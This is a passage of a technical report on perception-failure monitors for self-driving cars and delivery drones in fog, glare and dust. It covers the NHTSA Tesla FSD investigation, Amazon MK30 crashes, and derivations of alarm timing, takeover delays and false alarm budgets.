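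The US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after learning of four crashes through a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes. On 18 March 2026, it published two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). One closed the first stage of the investigation, and the other opened the second, an engineering analysis. NHTSA has to complete this analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*.

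| | Preliminary evaluation | Engineering analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 18 March 2026 |
| Vehicles (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Newest model year | 2024 | 2026 |
| Crashes | 4 at the start, 9 at the end | the same 9, with 6 more incidents to analyse |

One person died in the nine crashes and another was hurt. The rise in the number of vehicles is weak evidence of greater danger, since the second stage also covers two more model years.

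#### Alerts that came too late or not at all

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or it gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

Failing to detect a vehicle in the car's own path is both an error and a hazard. These crashes therefore count as failures of the monitor even under the strict standard of Guérin and colleagues, who judge monitors only by the errors they catch. Most of the experiments on recorded images would count an alarm half a second before impact as a correct detection, but a driver would have no time to brake.

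The agency has not published how many of the nine crashes had a late alert and how many had none, or how many occurred in each of glare, fog and dust. A monitor that never detected the glare needs better detection, but one that detected it and alerted late might need only a lower threshold or a shorter delay.

#### Tesla's estimate for its update

On 27 June 2024, Tesla reported to the agency a fatal crash that had occurred on 28 November 2023. It began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

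The update "may have affected" three of the crashes, but an earlier alert prevents a crash only if the driver notices it and reacts in time. The analysis implies that the update would have changed nothing in the other six cases. Even three could be an overestimate if Tesla's engineers used recordings of these crashes to develop the update, because they would then have tested it on the same events. The Volkswagen test described earlier had the same weakness.

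In March 2026, NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Without that information, nobody outside Tesla can compare crashes before and after the update. The agency is concerned about both the original monitor and the updated version.

#### Tesla's position on glare and fog

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA's summary, Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency has asked for a technical description, the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

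Judging by its name, the software works with the sensor's raw light readings rather than a processed picture. This could help where processing discards detail in very bright or dark areas. It can't recover detail where glare has already pushed a pixel to its maximum value, or restore contrast that fog or dust removed before the light reached the lens. Even if the claim about glare is entirely right, it would not address a large part of the investigation.

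When a user of the social network X wrote that Tesla's FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla also stated from its own account that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. These claims are hard to reconcile with a monitor meant to detect conditions in which the cameras don't work well enough.

### Design questions in the 2026 information request

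On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a letter with 24 numbered requests, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The letter contains questions, not findings, but some of the questions refer to design changes Tesla had already made. It is also a useful list of what an outsider needs to know to judge a monitor.

#### Two generations of vision failsafe

In the letter, NHTSA names two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks how large their training, validation and test sets were. This implies that both are learned models rather than fixed rules. A learned monitor can only be as good as its examples of bad visibility, so NHTSA also asks how many examples show fog, glare or airborne dust.

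For each failsafe, Tesla has to provide the classification threshold and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct non-alarms. A miss rate and a false alarm rate can be calculated from these counts, but the rates would be useful only if a miss means an undetected FSD error, not just unrecognised fog.

The letter also asks whether Tesla changed the thresholds because of photon counting. If engineers believed that the cameras now coped with glare, they might have made the monitor less sensitive to it, which would be dangerous if they were wrong.

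#### Fewer needless slowdowns

NHTSA also asks about every change Tesla has made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and the needless braking they cause in poor visibility. The request covers what Tesla did, such as adjusting a threshold or adding training data, and how the number of missed detections changed.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a fleet meets 100 dangerous episodes of poor visibility in a month and 50,000 harmless ones:

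| Alarm threshold | Dangerous episodes missed | Needless slowdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1,000 |
| High | 30 | 250 |

The high threshold prevents 750 needless slowdowns, an improvement drivers will notice within days, but it also triples the misses, adding 20. Most of the extra misses will end harmlessly because an attentive driver brakes or the road is clear, so months may pass before one leads to a crash that anyone investigates. A company that adjusts its monitor in response to complaints will therefore tend to set the threshold too high.

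A better monitor can reduce both numbers, and needless braking is itself dangerous when another car follows closely. Such changes are therefore no evidence that Tesla made its monitor worse. Comparing the counts before and after each change would show whether the monitor got worse.

#### A yellow alert without a chime

In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks for the reasons and for any tests of how well drivers recognise and respond to the new alert.

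A quieter alert may make sense if the message often appears in light haze that FSD handles well, because a red warning with a chime would teach drivers to ignore it and possibly more urgent warnings too. But a silent yellow message reaches only a driver who is looking at the screen. A driver squinting into low sun is looking at the road, and one who relies too much on FSD may be looking at neither. Making the alert quieter does not change the monitor's detection rate, but drivers may take seconds longer to react. An evaluation that ends when the monitor raises its alarm would miss this delay.

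For each crash, the letter asks Tesla to count visual alerts, visual alerts with sound, and "non-driver facing" alerts. The last kind matters most for finding the cause, because an alert that was logged but never reached the driver means that the monitor worked and the designers' decision not to alert the driver was at fault. If the car logged no alert at all, the monitor missed the condition.

#### The delay before a driver can react

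NHTSA also asks Tesla to divide the delay into parts for each type of poor visibility:

1. the time from when the fog, dust or glare comes into view until the system recognises it,
2. the time from recognition until the system decides whether to stay engaged,
3. the time from first detection until an alert,
4. the time from the alert until FSD switches off.

The first and third together give the delay before the driver learns of the problem, which is needed to calculate warning time. The agency also wants to know whether the car slows down before it hands over control. Slowing down would give an unprepared driver more time, whereas a car that only displays a message continues at full speed towards whatever it can't detect.

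A related request requires Tesla to give the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. These distances are more useful than knowing whether FSD "works in fog", because a car can drive safely at 20 miles per hour in fog that makes it unsafe at 60. Tesla also has to list any conditions that the monitor cannot recognise at all.

#### The driver as fallback

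NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that the drivers may not have known that FSD had met conditions it couldn't handle, or that they were responsible for stepping in. In its letter, NHTSA therefore quotes fifteen public statements and asks whether each implies more automation than the system has. When a user asked whether he could text while using a particular version, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". A video that Musk shared shows a driver making espresso with the seat moved back and the steering wheel out of reach.

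A handover alarm works only if the driver can take control within a few seconds. Marketing that encourages drivers to look away slows their response, so a monitor that warns early enough for an attentive driver warns them too late.

One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to changes in the monitor and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The document could just as easily be a study of a few scenes, or a proposal that Tesla rejected for good reasons, as the admission its title suggests. Until its contents are public, it adds little to the case for using several sensor types.

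Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, and a series of failures to respond could bring fines of up to $139 million. One question in the letter is whether Tesla intends to file a recall for any of its changes to the monitor and, if not, why not. Tesla may request confidential treatment for business information, so even a complete answer might not make the miss and false alarm counts public.

### Two Amazon drones and a false altitude

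On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg article republished by Claims Journal, reports that the first drone had dropped its package at a dummy house and returned to its landing pad when it cut the power to all six propellers, still 66 metres above the ground. The second did the same at 56 metres. Nobody was hurt.

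The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation accidents in the United States, told the New York Post that the crashed Amazon drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", as quoted in DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025). New software had produced a false altitude reading, which led the drones to stop their propellers, as they are designed to do after landing.

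#### The dispute about rain

The accounts disagree about whether it was raining. Bloomberg reports that the drones were flying through light rain and, citing NTSB documents, that the update had made the lidar sensors, which measured height above the ground, more prone to error in rain. A later FLYING article, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, reports that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day.

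The NTSB's database entry for the accident, WPR25LA063, doesn't resolve the conflict. As reproduced in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, it gives the probable cause as an "improper altitude indication from a recent software update" and doesn't mention rain or lidar. It classifies the weather as good enough for flying by sight, but that doesn't rule out light rain.

A final report normally outweighs the documents investigators collect along the way, so FLYING's account deserves more weight on this point, even though it is a single sentence in an article about another incident. Unlike the software error, the rain is not well established, so much of the coverage from May 2025 is wrong to list these crashes as proven weather accidents.

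The fault in these crashes lay in measuring altitude, and none of the accounts shows that a neural network misinterpreted the drone's surroundings. The crashes are therefore not evidence about perception monitors either. They are still relevant to designing fallbacks, because the software took an irreversible step based on a false reading.

#### The missing switches

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had two metal prongs underneath that the ground pushed in on landing. It registered a landing only if two of three sensors, the two prongs and the lidar, detected one. The MK30 does not have these prongs.

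In principle, two untouched switches would have outvoted the lidar under the old vote and kept the propellers running. The switches also fail for different reasons than a lidar does. Rain, dust or a new way of processing laser echoes does not affect whether a metal prong is pressed against the ground.

Amazon spokesperson Kate Kudrna rejected this reading, calling it "irresponsible" to assume that a different system would have prevented a past accident. She said the company had found other ways to replicate the removed sensors. Her objection has some merit, since nobody has tested an MK30 with switches and extra parts can fail too. But if Amazon's replacement was already installed in December 2024, it didn't prevent either crash. The company later said that the drone now uses several sensor inputs so that one wrong lidar reading can't cause an accident, but declined to explain how they work.

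Software could also have compared the reading with the drone's recent motion. A drone at 66 metres cannot reach the ground in a tenth of a second, so a sudden drop to zero must be wrong. This check requires almost no computation, but it would miss an altitude reading that drifted downwards at a believable speed.

#### Losing the second drone

The two crashes were a common-cause failure across a fleet. Both drones presumably ran the same new software, so the second was vulnerable to the same fault as the first.

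In October 2025, two MK30s hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. FLYING reports that the crane's operator was still looking into the first impact when the second drone struck. The planned altitude was about 200 feet, and the boom reached about 300 feet. These collisions look closer to a perception failure than the Oregon crashes do, since the drones flew into a large object. However, the preliminary reports that FLYING describes do not establish a cause or show that weather played a role.

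In both cases, the operator had a few minutes in which stopping the other flights would have saved a drone. An onboard monitor can't do this because it has no information about the other aircraft. After an unexplained loss, an operator's control software could hold or divert every drone on the same route or with the same software. This would needlessly interrupt some flights when a drone had only lost its radio link.

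### How operators restrict service in bad weather

Besides using onboard monitors, operators of driverless taxis and delivery drones can change how a vehicle drives, end a trip early or suspend service for the whole fleet.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, said in October 2025 that its cars handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures. When a car detects poor traction, it adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking. The company also has guidelines on when its cars operate, depending on local conditions. It does not say at what visibility, rain rate or snow depth it stops the service, or how often it does so. This customer announcement shows that weather limits exist, but not whether they are strict enough.

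The Cardington measurements showed that weather reports are poor predictors of a sensor's state. Waymo's approach addresses this problem by having each car act as a mobile weather station and share its data with the other cars in the city. A car that meets fog on a bridge could warn the cars behind it minutes before their own monitors have anything to detect, although the first car to arrive gets no warning.

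#### Amazon's pause for dust

Amazon provides the best-documented case of an operator suspending service because of degraded sensor data. After it began flying in the Arizona desert, Amazon found that dust could interfere with its drones' altitude sensors. It described inaccurate readings as "extremely rare" but suspended commercial flights in January 2025. The FAA approved Amazon's changes, including changes to the altitude sensing, on 12 March, and deliveries resumed in April.

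The pause came a month after the Oregon crashes, though Amazon said they weren't the "primary reason" for it. The dust problem became known without an accident that anyone has linked to it, which is how operating experience should reveal problems. The public learned of it only because Amazon chose to publish it.

#### Landing early

The MK30 can respond to trouble during a flight with what Amazon calls a "safe contingent landing". Unexpected weather, obstacles, other aircraft or, rarely, several failures at once can trigger it. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, uses its perception system to look for a clear spot and lands there. A recovery team then collects it. In November 2025, a drone in Waco, Texas, landed this way after its propellers clipped an internet cable.

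The Washington Examiner's *FAA investigating Amazon after drone cuts internet cable* quotes Amazon's website, which compares the procedure to an airliner diverting because of a change in the weather. The comparison understates the drone's difficulty, because an airliner diverts to an airport with a surveyed runway and a current weather report. The MK30 has to find its own landing spot using cameras and other sensors that the same weather may have degraded.

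Amazon simulates fog and blocked landing zones in its tests. Published results from those tests would be more informative than the landing in Waco, which followed a collision and provides no evidence about operation in bad weather.

### What accident records leave out

Records of crashes contain a monitor's failures and almost none of its successes. If an alert makes a driver slow down before a fog bank and nothing happens, there is no accident for anyone to report. Two invented monitors show how much this can hide. For simplicity, every timely alarm prevents a crash and every miss causes one:

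| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous episodes | 1,000 | 20 |
| Timely alarms | 990 | 10 |
| Crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Miss rate | 1% | 50% |

An investigator who sees only the crashes finds ten in each case, all with a late or missing alarm. The investigator can't tell from those files that one monitor is fifty times as likely to miss as the other. For the same reason, no one can calculate a miss rate from the nine Tesla crashes alone.

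Some drivers ignore warnings, so if early alerts were common, a few of the nine crashes would probably have involved a driver who did nothing after a timely warning. NHTSA describes no such crash. This fits a monitor that seldom warns early better than one that usually does, but nine cases are too few to conclude much, particularly since the agency selected them for poor visibility and its summaries are brief.

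#### Unknown exposure

Dividing nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles does not give a meaningful crash rate, because many owners may never use FSD, and those who do may rarely use it in fog. A useful rate requires the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. Interpreting it also requires the crash rate of people driving themselves in the same conditions, since they also hit cars they can't see.

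NHTSA has asked Tesla for the number of active FSD subscriptions and the monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The mileage data would let NHTSA calculate crashes per mile with FSD switched on. Calculating the rate in fog would also require matching each trip with visibility data.

Mileage totals from other operators have the same problem. Waymo reports more than 100 million fully autonomous miles, but only tens of thousands of miles in snow, and it doesn't specify how many of those were driverless. If a company drove 50,000 miles in snow without a crash, its record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate in snow as high as one crash every 17,000 miles. This assumes that crashes occur independently, and it holds no matter how many miles the company has driven in other weather.

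Weather restrictions also distort the record. An operator that suspends operations in dense fog will have no crashes in fog, and it might see that clean record as a reason to relax the restriction.

#### Crashes that nobody counted

Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD uniformly. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. The number of missing crashes is unknown. Low-speed collisions in fog are probably more likely to be missing than fatal collisions, because they may leave only an insurance claim, while fatal collisions attract police and reporters.

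Of the nine known cases, seven came from mandatory crash reports or the press and two from Tesla. NHTSA lists no owner complaint as a basis for the investigation. That is understandable, because a driver who hits a car in low sun will probably blame the sun. To complain about the monitor, the driver would have to know that the car had one and that it should have given a warning.

Definitions exclude some cases too. The 2026 letter counts a crash only if FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds before it. A crash would be left out if the driver took over 20 seconds beforehand and was still disoriented by the fog. The letter also defines reduced visibility as conditions that the car can't clear for itself, and it gives ordinary rain as an example of what wipers can clear. Crashes caused by drops on the window might therefore be left out of the investigation, although such drops caused some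 of the worst and most erratic camera images at Cardington.

Aviation partly fills the gaps in accident records with voluntary reports of incidents that did not end in an accident. NASA collects these from pilots, controllers and others, including drone operators, and cautions that they give only a minimum count. If 881 people report a certain kind of event, at least 881 such events occurred, but the true number is unknown. NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the counts because they explain why something happened. A drone pilot's description of how the aircraft behaved as mist came in can give engineers a scenario to reproduce, even though it can't show how common that scenario is.

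However, pilots can only report what they notice, and a monitor's misses are easy to overlook when nothing goes wrong. To find these misses, an operator would have to record sensor data from ordinary trips in bad weather, label a random sample and count how often the perception network failed without an alarm. Vehicles already carry the necessary sensors, but the operator would have to pay for data storage and labeling, and would be creating evidence against its own product.

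## Setting requirements for a monitor

Before engineers can judge a monitor, they have to set its requirements, which they derive from a hazard. For example, a car in fog may be travelling too fast to stop within the distance at which its perception network can detect a person. From this hazard, engineers can work out what the monitor has to detect, how soon and how reliably it has to do so, how many false alarms are acceptable, and what the car should do after an alarm.

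### What to detect

Ferreira and colleagues illustrate the first step with an industrial robot. A hazard analysis produces the plain-language objective that the robot must not collide with a human. Engineers then turn this objective into a condition a monitor can check, such as whether the robot's braking distance is shorter than the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle.

Software can do part of this translation. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo and colleagues, 2020) describes a NASA project in which an engineer writes a requirement in restricted English, such as that a drone in flight must always stay at least 250 feet horizontally or 50 feet vertically from another aircraft. One tool converts the sentence into a logical formula, and a second turns the formula into code that checks the condition in flight and alerts the operator. The project was still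 in progress in 2020. This approach works only if every quantity in the sentence corresponds to a signal that the aircraft has.

This step is harder for a neural network that processes camera images. Individual pixel values don't show whether a person is on the road, and a car that stopped for everything its laser detected would hardly be usable. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the condition must refer to the network's input, internal activity or output. They also suggest limiting it to situations where an error is dangerous. In one study they cite, an obstacle detector's errors threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles.

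"Detect fog" would be a poor requirement for the car, because thick fog does little harm at walking pace, while light fog can matter on a motorway. A better requirement would be: "While the car is driving itself, whenever the network's detection distance is shorter than the car's stopping distance, the monitor shall request a lower speed within a set time." The car can calculate its stopping distance from its speed and an assumed grip. It can't measure the detection distance directly, so the monitor has to estimate it from signs such as contrast.

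### How soon the car must respond

Suppose a car is travelling at speed $v$ when its network first detects a person at distance $d$. After a delay $t$, the car brakes with deceleration $a$. It stops in time if

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} \le d$$

The first term is the distance the car covers during the delay, and the second is its braking distance. The delay includes the time that the network and the monitor need, plus the driver's response if a person has to brake. The highest safe speed is

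$$v = -at + \sqrt{a^2t^2 + 2ad}$$

With $d$ = 100 metres and $a$ = 6 m/s² (firm braking on a dry road), the maximum speed is about 29 metres per second if the total delay is 1 second. If the delay is 4 seconds, to let a person take over, the maximum falls to about 18 metres per second. The table also includes the detection distances from the earlier fog example, where visibility was 100 metres and the network detected a pedestrian in dark clothes at 54 metres and one in a grey coat at 23 metres.

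| Detection distance | Highest safe speed, 1 s delay | Highest safe speed, 4 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 29 m/s (105 km/h) | 18 m/s (65 km/h) |
| 54 m | 20 m/s (73 km/h) | 11 m/s (40 km/h) |
| 23 m | 12 m/s (42 km/h) | 5 m/s (19 km/h) |

A car that brakes by itself can drive faster with a detection distance of 54 metres than a car that relies on its driver can with 100 metres. On a wet road, where the deceleration $a$ might be 3 m/s², the maximum speeds for a detection distance of 100 metres fall to 22 metres per second for the car that brakes by itself and 15 for the car that relies on its driver.

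The same formula gives the warning time. At 25 metres per second, a car with a detection distance of 100 metres needs the last 52 metres for braking. It covers the other 48 metres in 1.9 seconds, and the monitor's detection time and the driver's reaction time must together fit within that time. This is why the US investigators asked Tesla to break down its delay into separate parts.

A car that runs into a fog bank is already going too fast when the detection distance shrinks. If it is travelling at 29 m/s and the detection distance drops to 54 metres, it has to slow to 20 m/s. Gentle braking at 3 m/s² takes 3 seconds and 74 metres. If the monitor needs 2 seconds to raise the alarm, the car covers another 58 metres at full speed. Over most of those 132 metres, the car could not avoid a dark-clothed pedestrian detected at 54 metres. A faster monitor shortens this stretch, but only a warning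 from further ahead, for example from another car, can remove it.

### Two deadlines for a drone

A drone that runs into fog also has to avoid obstacles, but its battery sets a second deadline. It can still return home if

$$T \ge \frac{x}{v_h} + t_l + t_r$$

Here $T$ is the flight time left in the battery, $x$ is the distance to home, $v_h$ is the drone's ground speed on the way back, $t_l$ is the time needed to land, and $t_r$ is a reserve.

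Suppose a drone is 4 kilometres from home with 720 seconds of flight time left. It is flying outwards at 20 metres per second with the wind behind it, and would return against the wind at 10 metres per second. The flight home takes 400 seconds, landing takes 60 and the reserve is 120, which leaves a margin of 140 seconds. Each further second of outward flight uses one second of that margin and adds two seconds to the return. If power consumption stays constant, the drone has to turn back within about 47 seconds.

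The deadline for avoiding a mast is much shorter. A drone that can brake at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If fog hides the mast until the drone is 80 metres away, the total delay before braking can be at most 1.5 seconds.

A drone in fog has one deadline for slowing down and a later one for abandoning its delivery, and a single alarm threshold would suit these badly. The drone could slow down within a second on weak evidence, then take perhaps half a minute to check whether the fog is lasting before deciding to abandon the delivery. Slowing down also extends the second deadline, because the drone moves away from home more slowly.

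If the drone misses that deadline, it has to land nearby, which requires detecting people on the ground. In fog as dense as in the car example, its network might stop detecting a person in dark clothes at roughly 54 metres. A drone flying at 80 metres would then have to descend before it could check its landing spot. Its designers need to decide in advance whether that descent is acceptable or whether the drone must turn back before the fog gets that dense.

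### How quickly people take over

Whether 4 seconds is enough for a takeover depends on the driver and the situation. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and measures takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Across 520 cases from the literature, study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. In 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, the mean was 1.14 seconds. Manufacturers' records often come from test drivers who are watching the road, so the shorter mean is a poor guide to how quickly someone watching a video would take over.

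A requirement also should not be based on the average takeover time, because a minority of drivers take far longer. Experimenters often give distracted drivers 7 seconds to take over, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most drivers in real situations. The studies they compare recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended time is 6 seconds longer than the takeover time.

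Drivers need this extra time because the danger can grow after they take control. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) reports 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads. It examines 2,031 in which the car was still closing in on a vehicle ahead when the driver-assistance system switched off. Time to collision is the time until the two vehicles would meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, its minimum was lower in the five seconds after the system switched off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after switch-off.

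These drivers were supervising the system, and many intervened on their own initiative. In about two-thirds of the cases where they braked or steered, they started before the system switched off. Drivers who are reading when an alarm sounds will probably need longer, so the 1.2 seconds should count as a minimum allowance for recovery.

Drivers may respond quickly to a takeover request without responding safely. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' notice but most safely with 7. In another study it cites, drivers understood the situation best with 16 to 30 seconds. But Liang and colleagues warn that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it.

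#### Takeovers in fog

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (Peng, Chen and Chen, 2022) tested takeovers in fog. In a driving simulator, 30 people watched videos while their car followed another at 80 km/h, either in clear weather or in fog with 140 metres' visibility. When a voice asked them to take over, they needed 3.12 seconds on average to press the button for manual driving and another 3.89 seconds to start steering, braking or accelerating. The slowest took 21.2 seconds for the second step.

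At 80 km/h, the car travels 156 metres during the average total delay of 7 seconds, which is more than the visibility in the fog. With that delay and a detection distance of 100 metres, the formula above gives a highest safe speed of 12 metres per second, or 45 km/h. Drivers completed the second step faster in an emergency, taking 2.73 seconds when the car ahead braked hard, compared with 5.29 seconds when it kept its speed.

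Fog made no significant difference to either step, but the car ahead was only about 45 to 90 metres away and remained visible. The result may not hold in denser fog, where a driver might have to search for the hazard first. *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that darkness may lengthen takeovers and treats weather as another important influence. Participants also knew that a request was coming, since each went through 18 takeovers, so the experiment provides little evidence of how reliably drivers respond to an alarm after months without one.

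Some production cars give drivers far less time to take over than any of these studies recommend. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* tested two cars in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. The cars issued takeover warnings an average of 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Hardly any driver could respond in that time, so an engineer shouldn't count the driver as a fallback in these situations.

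### How many misses are acceptable

A monitor's acceptable miss rate depends on how often the network fails dangerously and how often the fallback works. Suppose a car spends 1% of its driving time in fog, where its network misses a person in the car's path about once per 100 hours of fog. Without a monitor, this happens about once per 10,000 hours of driving. If the target is one collision per 10 million hours, the monitor and fallback together may fail in at most 1 in 1,000 of these cases.

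If the fallback is a driver who responds too late to one alarm in 20, the collision rate would be 50 times the acceptable rate even with a perfect monitor. Engineers then have to choose a more reliable fallback, such as automatic slowing, or restrict where and when the car drives itself. If automatic slowing fails once in 2,000 alarms, the monitor can be allowed to miss about one dangerous failure in 2,000.

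Aviation targets can be stricter still. Baumeister and colleagues report that Volocopter, the maker of the VoloDrone, aims for no more than one failure in a billion flight hours. No test flight programme could confirm a rate that low directly, so engineers have to calculate it from the failure rates of individual parts.

The result can depend almost entirely on whether successive errors are independent. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* works through the risk of hitting a stopped car:

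1. The car meets a stopped car every 500 metres. At 40 km/h and ten frames per second, that is 0.0022 stopped cars per frame.
2. The network's error rate is 0.23 per frame.
3. Every error causes a crash.

Multiplying these figures gives 0.00051 crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. The paper calls the third assumption conservative, but that assumption contradicts the paper's scenario, in which the car crashes only after 14 misses in a row. If misses were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in 800 million. The car meets 80 stopped cars an hour, so it would crash about once in 10 million hours.

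The two answers differ by a factor of more than 100 million, although the error rate per frame is the same. Real misses come in runs, so the true rate lies in between. A requirement should therefore limit how often the network and the monitor both fail throughout an approach to an object, because a limit on the miss rate per frame cannot ensure that this is rare.

### The false alarm budget

A monitor that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false alarm rate of 1% produces 360 false alarms an hour. If drivers will accept one needless takeover request in ten hours, the monitor may raise a false alarm in only one of 360,000 decisions.

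Even a low rate of needless alarms can mean many alarms per hour. When *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* counted only dangerous misses, its fuzzy monitor raised needless alarms on 3.2% of images, by far the lowest rate in the comparison. At ten images per second, that would be about 1,150 needless alarms an hour.

The usual remedy is to require several alarms in a row. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would occur with a probability of one in a million, or about once in 28 hours. But a reflection or a dark underpass can mislead the monitor for a second or more. Suppose that the false alarm rate is still 1%, but each false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame. The 360 false alarms then form 36 episodes an hour, with an average length of ten frames. The table compares the two cases for a car travelling at 25 metres per second:

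| Alarms required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, correlated | Added delay | Distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 360 | 36 | 0 s | 0 m |
| 3 | 0.04 | 29 | 0.2 s | 5 m |
| 10 | practically 0 | 14 | 0.9 s | 23 m |
| 30 | practically 0 | 1.7 | 2.9 s | 73 m |

When errors are correlated, requiring three alarms in a row removes only a fifth of the false alarms. Requiring 30 still leaves more than one an hour and takes longer than the 1.9 seconds of warning time in the braking example. The rule also causes misses, because one frame without an alarm resets the count. If a monitor has an independent 80% chance of catching each bad frame, it has only an 11% chance of catching ten given bad frames in a row. Requiring alarms on eight frames out of ten would allow for up to two missed frames.

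Evidence from another source usually helps more than more frames from the same camera. A reflection that causes a camera monitor to err for a second probably won't affect a lidar's count of echoes from fog. Fog would affect both, which is useful here because both monitors should then raise an alarm.

### What happens after the alarm

The acceptable false alarm rate also depends on the response. Slowing down slightly delays the trip by a few seconds, a takeover request interrupts the driver, and an emergency stop on a motorway can cause a crash. An engineer might allow several needless slowdowns an hour, one needless takeover request in ten hours and one needless stop in many thousands of hours. The monitor can then use a low threshold for slowing down and much higher ones for the other two responses.

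This order also gives a driver more time. If a car travelling at 25 metres per second starts to brake gently at 2 m/s² when it alerts the driver to take over, it slows to 11 metres per second after 7 seconds. According to the speed table, it can then stop within a detection distance of 54 metres, even after a further delay of 4 seconds. Without braking, the car would still be travelling at 25 metres per second when the average driver in the fog experiment took control.

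The requirements also have to cover the return to normal driving. In patchy fog, a car that uses the same threshold for slowing down and speeding up could switch between the two every few seconds. It could instead slow down when the estimated detection distance falls below 60 metres and speed up again only after the distance has stayed above 80 metres for half a minute. The right gap between the two distances depends on how uncertain the estimate is.

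### Making a weather limit measurable

An operational design domain (ODD) that excludes "heavy fog" doesn't specify when a monitor should raise an alarm. The names of weather conditions also don't reliably predict a network's performance. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather* (2026), a detector still found the main types of vehicle in fog but detected fewer objects in rain and missed pedestrians and buses at night. An ODD that banned fog but allowed rain would have excluded the condition this detector handled better.

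A useful limit is set on a quantity that the vehicle can measure or estimate while driving and that predicts how well its own network works. Detection distance meets the second condition by definition, while the measurements at Cardington showed that rain rate often does not. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (2025) proposes a metric of this kind, the distance out to which detection remains reliable under a chosen decision rule. The paper applies it to a vehicle and a dummy pedestrian in clear daylight, daytime rain, nighttime rain, and nighttime rain under streetlights.

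Engineers can use such test results to set a visibility limit. They first measure the detection distance at several levels of visibility, then use the braking formula to find the highest safe speed at each level. Finally, they decide the lowest speed that is safe for the journey. If driving below 60 km/h on a motorway is too dangerous, a car with a 1-second delay needs a detection distance of at least 40 metres. The ODD ends at the visibility below which the network's detection distance is less than 40 metres.

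The tests have to include the people who are hardest for the network to detect. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) simulated pedestrians crossing in front of a car. The detector was inconsistent even in 25 runs with fixed weather, and the paper traced its failures to small size, especially in children, to low contrast or clutter, and to fog. A visibility limit based on adults in bright clothes would therefore be too lenient. The fog tests cannot supply the limit, because they used only five runs for each type of pedestrian and a fog setting of 50%, which does not correspond to a visibility in metres.

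*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* derives an operational design domain (ODD) from test results in a different way. It allows clear, partly cloudy, overcast and snowy weather because the detector was reliable in groups of images with those labels. It then excludes two combinations of conditions in which the detector was unreliable. One is a clear night on a city street with a brightness of 18.167, a contrast score of 2.18 and a clearness score of 0.12.

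These three numbers are far more specific than "poor visibility", but they describe one typical image and don't set a boundary. An engineer still has to decide whether a brightness of 25 falls inside or outside that boundary. The paper acknowledges that a single example may represent its group poorly and recommends larger labelled datasets.

### Wherever a person could still see the object

Another way to set the limit is to compare the network with people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* that a change in an image that doesn't affect a person's decision shouldn't affect the network's either. To make this testable, they altered photographs in eight ways, including frost, blur, brightness and contrast. About 2,000 participants saw images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car.

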